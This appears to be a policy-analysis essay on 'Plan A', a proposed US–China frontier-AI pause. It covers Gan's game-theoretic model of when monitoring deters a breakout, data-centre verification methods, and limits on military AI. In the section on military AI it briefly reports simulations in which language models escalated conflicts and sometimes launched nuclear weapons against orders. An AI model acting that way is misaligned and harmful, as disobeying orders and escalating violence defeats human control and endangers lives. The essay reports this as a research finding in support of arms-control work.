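Plan A covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and does not ban any weapons. But armed forces, including the Pentagon, increasingly use the same models as everyone else. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A ceiling on what companies may train would therefore also limit what armed forces can buy for planning campaigns or attacking networks.

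That ceiling would be high enough for military AI to keep improving until 2035, along with other AI, and even the paused models would match the best human planners and hackers. The limit would not cover the software that lets a drone recognise a vehicle, which takes far less computing to train. Plan A would prevent a future breakthrough, such as an AI able to disable a rival's defences, but would not affect most of the weapons that armies are buying now. The great powers would still have to give up more than under any AI agreement they have accepted so far, because American and Chinese companies would have to put off models they intend to build.

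### When both sides would rather comply

Gan's model has two countries, a leader in AI and a follower, and each can either pause or secretly advance. Each country values its own survival at 1 and control over the world that AI creates at 4. If neither gets ahead, they share control equally. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

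| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| A country breaks out while its rival waits | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A country waits while its rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again, so without monitoring both countries race and get 1.0 instead of 2.5.

Monitoring can change that. Let m be the rate at which inspectors would discover a breakout, in findings per month, and let w be the response window, the time the other country has to answer before it loses its position. The chance that a breakout goes unnoticed for the whole window is e^(−mw). A cheat that escapes notice gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, its rival restarts development and both get 1.0. The rival would carry out this threat, because racing is better for it than waiting (1.0 against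 0.6). Cheating is therefore worth 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw) on average, and complying is at least as good if

1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5, which means m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w ≈ 0.383/w.

This is the deterrence bound. The shorter the window, the more monitoring the agreement needs.

Monitoring also costs money. Gan sets the price at 27m for each country, paid in advance. A country will accept the agreement only if it still does at least as well as in a race:

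2.5 − 27m ≥ 1.0, which means m ≤ 1.5/27 ≈ 0.0556.

This is the participation bound. The agreement is possible only if both bounds hold, which requires 0.383/w to be no more than 0.0556. The critical response window is therefore 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating would outweigh the agreement's benefits.

### Why time runs out

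When the pause starts, the follower is six months behind, but it would need 12 months to overtake a leader that had stopped. At first, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas. As the gap closes, fewer of those ideas are left to absorb, so the follower has to finish catching up through its own slower research.

During the pause both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast, so research speed doubles every year. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but the later a breakout starts, the less time it takes to close that gap.

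| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window shrinks to the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. By month 24 inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would get less than the 1.0 they expect from a race, so neither would agree to pay. A fixed deadline for detection would also fail because the window keeps shrinking. Inspectors who took ten months to find a breakout would meet a one-year deadline. That would be soon enough for a breakout that began in the first month of the pause, but more than a month too late for one that began in month 12.

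Gan then changes the assumptions one at a time:

| Change | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month the agreement works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |

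Gan's pause lasts 36 months. With monitoring at half the cost, the agreement works until month 31.8, when too little of the pause remains for a breakout to succeed before the planned restart. That is enough for a three-year pause, but Plan A's would last five years. If Gan's assumptions still held, the window would fall below 3.45 months at about month 37.

Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. In Gan's simulation, it reduces the risk during a 36-month pause by 32 per cent. Applying that cut to the 10 per cent risk assumed in the payoffs raises the value of cooperating to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting by comparison and lets both countries tolerate more inspection.

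### When the rivals are nearly equal

All these dates depend on the follower having much less compute than the leader. If it had equal compute but were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, because the gains from its own research would not run out as the gains from copying do. In that case, an agreement could never start at the normal cost of monitoring, but it could at half that cost.

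If the two countries were equal in capability as well, any secret progress would put the cheat ahead at once. Everything would then depend on how long a lead it needed to win:

| Lead that decides the contest | Last month the agreement works |
|---|---|
| 6 months | Never |
| 9 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 22.8 |

These results matter more for Plan A than the main example does. Kokotajlo wants companies in several countries to reach similar levels before the pause, so that no government or company can dominate the others. In Gan's model, that equality leaves less time to respond to a breakout. Plan A's aims of preventing a concentration of power and keeping the agreement stable therefore conflict.

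A large and lasting lead would also make the agreement harder to sustain. If the leader expected to hold 55 per cent of control after a race, the agreement would end at month 10.8, because the follower would gain less from a pause that preserved its smaller share. At 60 per cent, it would end at month 2.9.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the payoffs assigned to survival and control, and the results are sensitive to them. If control were worth 10 instead of 4, the critical window would be 8.7 months, and the agreement would end just before month 12. If control were worth 20, the window would fall back to about 6.7 months, because the countries would gain so much from cooperating that they could pay for more monitoring. The follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, so the model does not independently support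 the project's picture of the race.

A government can count as "deterred" here even though its breakout would probably succeed. At the threshold, inspectors have only a 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time, which is enough to make cheating no better than complying for a government that cares only about its average outcome. Even if both countries spent their whole gain on monitoring at the start of the pause, that chance would be only 49 per cent. A defence ministry that wanted 90 per cent would have to spend more than three times what the agreement is worth.

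Monitoring doesn't rule out a race, either. If each government expects the other to cheat, cheating remains the best reply even after both have admitted inspectors. For the agreement to hold, each side also needs a reason to expect the other to comply, and the model does not provide one.

Gan counts the cost of inspectors and equipment but not what inspections might reveal to a rival, which is the transparency–security trade-off. This omission is serious because the agreement has little room for extra costs. Gan assumes monitoring costs 27 per unit, and the agreement can't start if it costs more than 47. Security damage worth three-quarters of the price of each unit of inspection would therefore make the pause impossible from the first day.

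The model also treats the moment when the follower overtakes the paused leader as decisive. But in Gan's simulation, even if the leader paused for the full 36 months while the follower cheated, the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6. A short lead therefore matters only if a country can use it at once, for instance to break into its rival's military networks. Whether it could do so is a military question outside the scope of the economic model.

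Finally, the scenario's risks differ from the figures of 10, 20 and 40 per cent. In the simulation, a 36-month pause followed by further development carries a 2.3 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a race carries 80 per cent. At that risk, a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting than to race too. Its threat to restart would not be credible, so no amount of monitoring could deter a breakout. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be survivable enough for the threat to work, but by month 10.4 the window would be too short. The agreement would therefore hold for about four months, and only if the two countries got through the first six without that deterrent.

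The problem remains when Gan lowers the assumed risk of full-speed development by one country from 75 to 25 per cent. The threat to restart is then believable from the beginning, but the two countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement works only until month 0.1.

### Plan A's answer to growing compute

The window shrinks only if a secret project has more chips each month. Under Plan A, every new chip would go to an audited data centre, so the project would have only the chips it had hidden at the start. If that worked, the window would not shrink. This is the best reply to Gan's result, but it depends entirely on the inspections at chip factories.

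The hidden project could still be dangerous. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow, which is close to the 1.5 per cent that Plan A warns inspectors might miss. Yet Gan's follower overtakes the leader in a year, while Plan A estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade. Much of the difference arises because Gan measures the time to pass a leader that has stopped, whereas Plan A measures the time to reach a decisive advantage.

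A government could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors and using all the chips it had declared. Kokotajlo says that compute might have grown ten- or even a hundredfold by then, so the race would be faster than if there had never been a deal. Plan A's remedy is to disable or destroy the data centres the two countries had built since the agreement. Each could hold a switch that disables the other's new chips, or they could build in third countries, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that either could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its territory.

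This threat might work where Gan's doesn't, since a country can destroy chips without joining a race that would probably kill everyone. But the switches would be attractive targets for hackers, and a country could lose much of its economy to a false alarm. The host countries might also object to an attack on their soil.

### How inspectors could check a data centre

Like Lamberth and Scharre's work, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats compute as the most promising thing to verify. Inspectors would have two jobs. They would check that known data centres did only what their owners declared, and they would look for data centres that nobody had declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification that could do this largely independently of one another:

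| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they run | Some versions are common, but none is secure enough against a determined state |
| Network taps | Devices on the cables compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but largely untested |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors check that the declared work accounts for all the power used | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
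| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready, effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Ready, effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | In use, but harder for third parties to verify |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make much more progress. The human layers could start soon, but a secret project with a few loyal staff might evade them. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), simple inspections could begin immediately if governments let inspectors into the buildings to count chips and install cameras.

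Most recent engineering work has gone into network taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap on every cable that carries data into or out of a data centre. The tap turns the data into a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. The inspectors keep the codes while the owner keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick some codes, and the owner must send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks that data against the declared work.

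The design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also checks random samples of the records, which takes much less work than checking them all. If 1 per cent of the records were false, 300 random checks would miss all of them only about 5 per cent of the time. The facility has no connection to outside networks, so inspectors should learn only whether the records match. Neither country has to trust chips that the other made.

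The verification systems are at an early stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the developer Amodo, describes a pilot that reruns samples of work captured by network taps, and a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such equipment. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that participants in a 2026 workshop mostly agreed on a minimum design but had not yet published the details. Astral Codex Ten expects the technology to take one or two years. That may be enough time to build the devices, but states would also have to convince themselves that the devices were secure.

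Daley warns that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Records of when chips are busy, combined with satellite images and job advertisements, could show how fast a country can mobilise its compute, and future AI may extract more from the same records. A government that fears this will release less data. Its rival will then be less certain of compliance and ask for more data. Daley proposes designing systems that can separate proof of compliance from other information, and letting the inspected country check what the inspectors kept. Nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile state.

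Compute will also become a poorer measure of danger. Companies can now improve a model's results by giving it more time to reason, without a new training run. And if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after its owner has copied the finished model, shutting down the data centre achieves little.

### Could inspections reach military programmes?

Baker and colleagues say their verification layers could check limits on military AI, but only for work that uses thousands of chips for months. A secret military model of that size would be about as easy to detect as a civilian one. The obstacle is that inspectors would need access to clusters that also run intelligence or war-planning software.

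Weapons in the field are much harder to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford study, finds that many agreements on AI look verifiable but sees severe political barriers to regulating AI inside mobile devices such as weapons. *AI Verification*, an older report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests that inspectors examine only the parts of a weapon that a rule covers. They would look for AI chips, see what the chips control, and record a hash of the approved software. If an army updated the weapon after the inspectors left, they could use the hash to detect the change, but only if they could return and examine the same weapon, which few armies would allow.

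Even full access would not show how a model will behave in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a paper for a major machine-learning conference, say that no existing method can verify that an advanced model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. They cite simulations in which language models escalated conflicts suddenly, and in some cases launched nuclear weapons against orders. Those models are now old and the scenarios were artificial, but the verification problem is still unsolved. Inspectors of Soviet missiles could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons, but no comparable measurement exists for how a model will behave.

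Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, conclude that AI researchers should help lead arms control research instead of leaving it to diplomats. They want researchers to define dangerous capabilities precisely, develop ways to inspect models without exposing secrets, and study how rival AI systems could cooperate. They also suggest limiting compute only for military AI, which would spare civilian companies. That limit would be hard to enforce when military and civilian work share the same clusters. They also concede that nobody has shown that more compute makes military systems more dangerous.

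They accept that software may be even harder to check than biological weapons, whose treaty still has no inspections, and that it may be too early for arms control on AI. But technical work can begin before governments are ready to negotiate. Daley gives the example of a group of scientists who spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Those methods later became part of the verification system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. The work was useful because it was finished when governments wanted it, but AI researchers are unlikely to have two decades.

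### Who would have to agree

Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports Plan A's estimate that such an agreement would have about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. He argues that Plan A confuses a shared interest with a bargain that each side has reason to keep. Gan's model shows that such a bargain is possible, but only under narrow conditions.

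The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published a bleaker argument that if the winner takes everything, both states will race even when they know the technology is unsafe, because they see defeat as worse than a shared risk of extinction. Gan's model also predicts a race without monitoring. The two differ on whether a country can detect a breakout and respond in time, and if it can't, the Lowy argument is correct.

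*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how governments would see each other's compute but not how they would settle disputes during the pause. Washington and Beijing would have to decide together when a model was safe enough to raise the ceiling, and each would have an interest in rules that favoured its own companies.

The scenario assumes a wise American president. A real one would face resistance at home from AI laboratories that had to publish their research, chipmakers that could sell only to licensed customers, and a Pentagon that in 2026 would not accept two restrictions from a single supplier. Opponents could undermine the agreement without openly rejecting it. Daley recalls that critics of a complete nuclear test ban argued that no amount of monitoring was adequate because a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity,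 which was possible but difficult. Opponents of a pause could make the same argument about every imaginable way of hiding chips.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He expects this to slow China too, because its progress relies heavily on American research. Gan's model supports this approach, but only for a limited time. In the model, a leader that stopped alone could wait 12 months before the follower overtook it, and if the leader used those months for safety research, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 80 to 29 per cent. Negotiators would therefore have a year at most, and less if China is not as dependent on American ideas as Gan assumes.

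The time would be valuable if researchers used it to learn how to make AI reliably follow human intentions. Kokotajlo doubts that people could do this without AI help even in ten years, but thinks a very large number of trustworthy, expert-level AI systems might do it in a few years. He still puts the chance of a total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 per cent.

The agreement may also come too late. In the scenario it begins in 2029, but in November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. If that is right, governments that wanted a pause before then would have to rely at first on chip counts, cameras, whistleblowers and spies, because the network taps would still be in testing.
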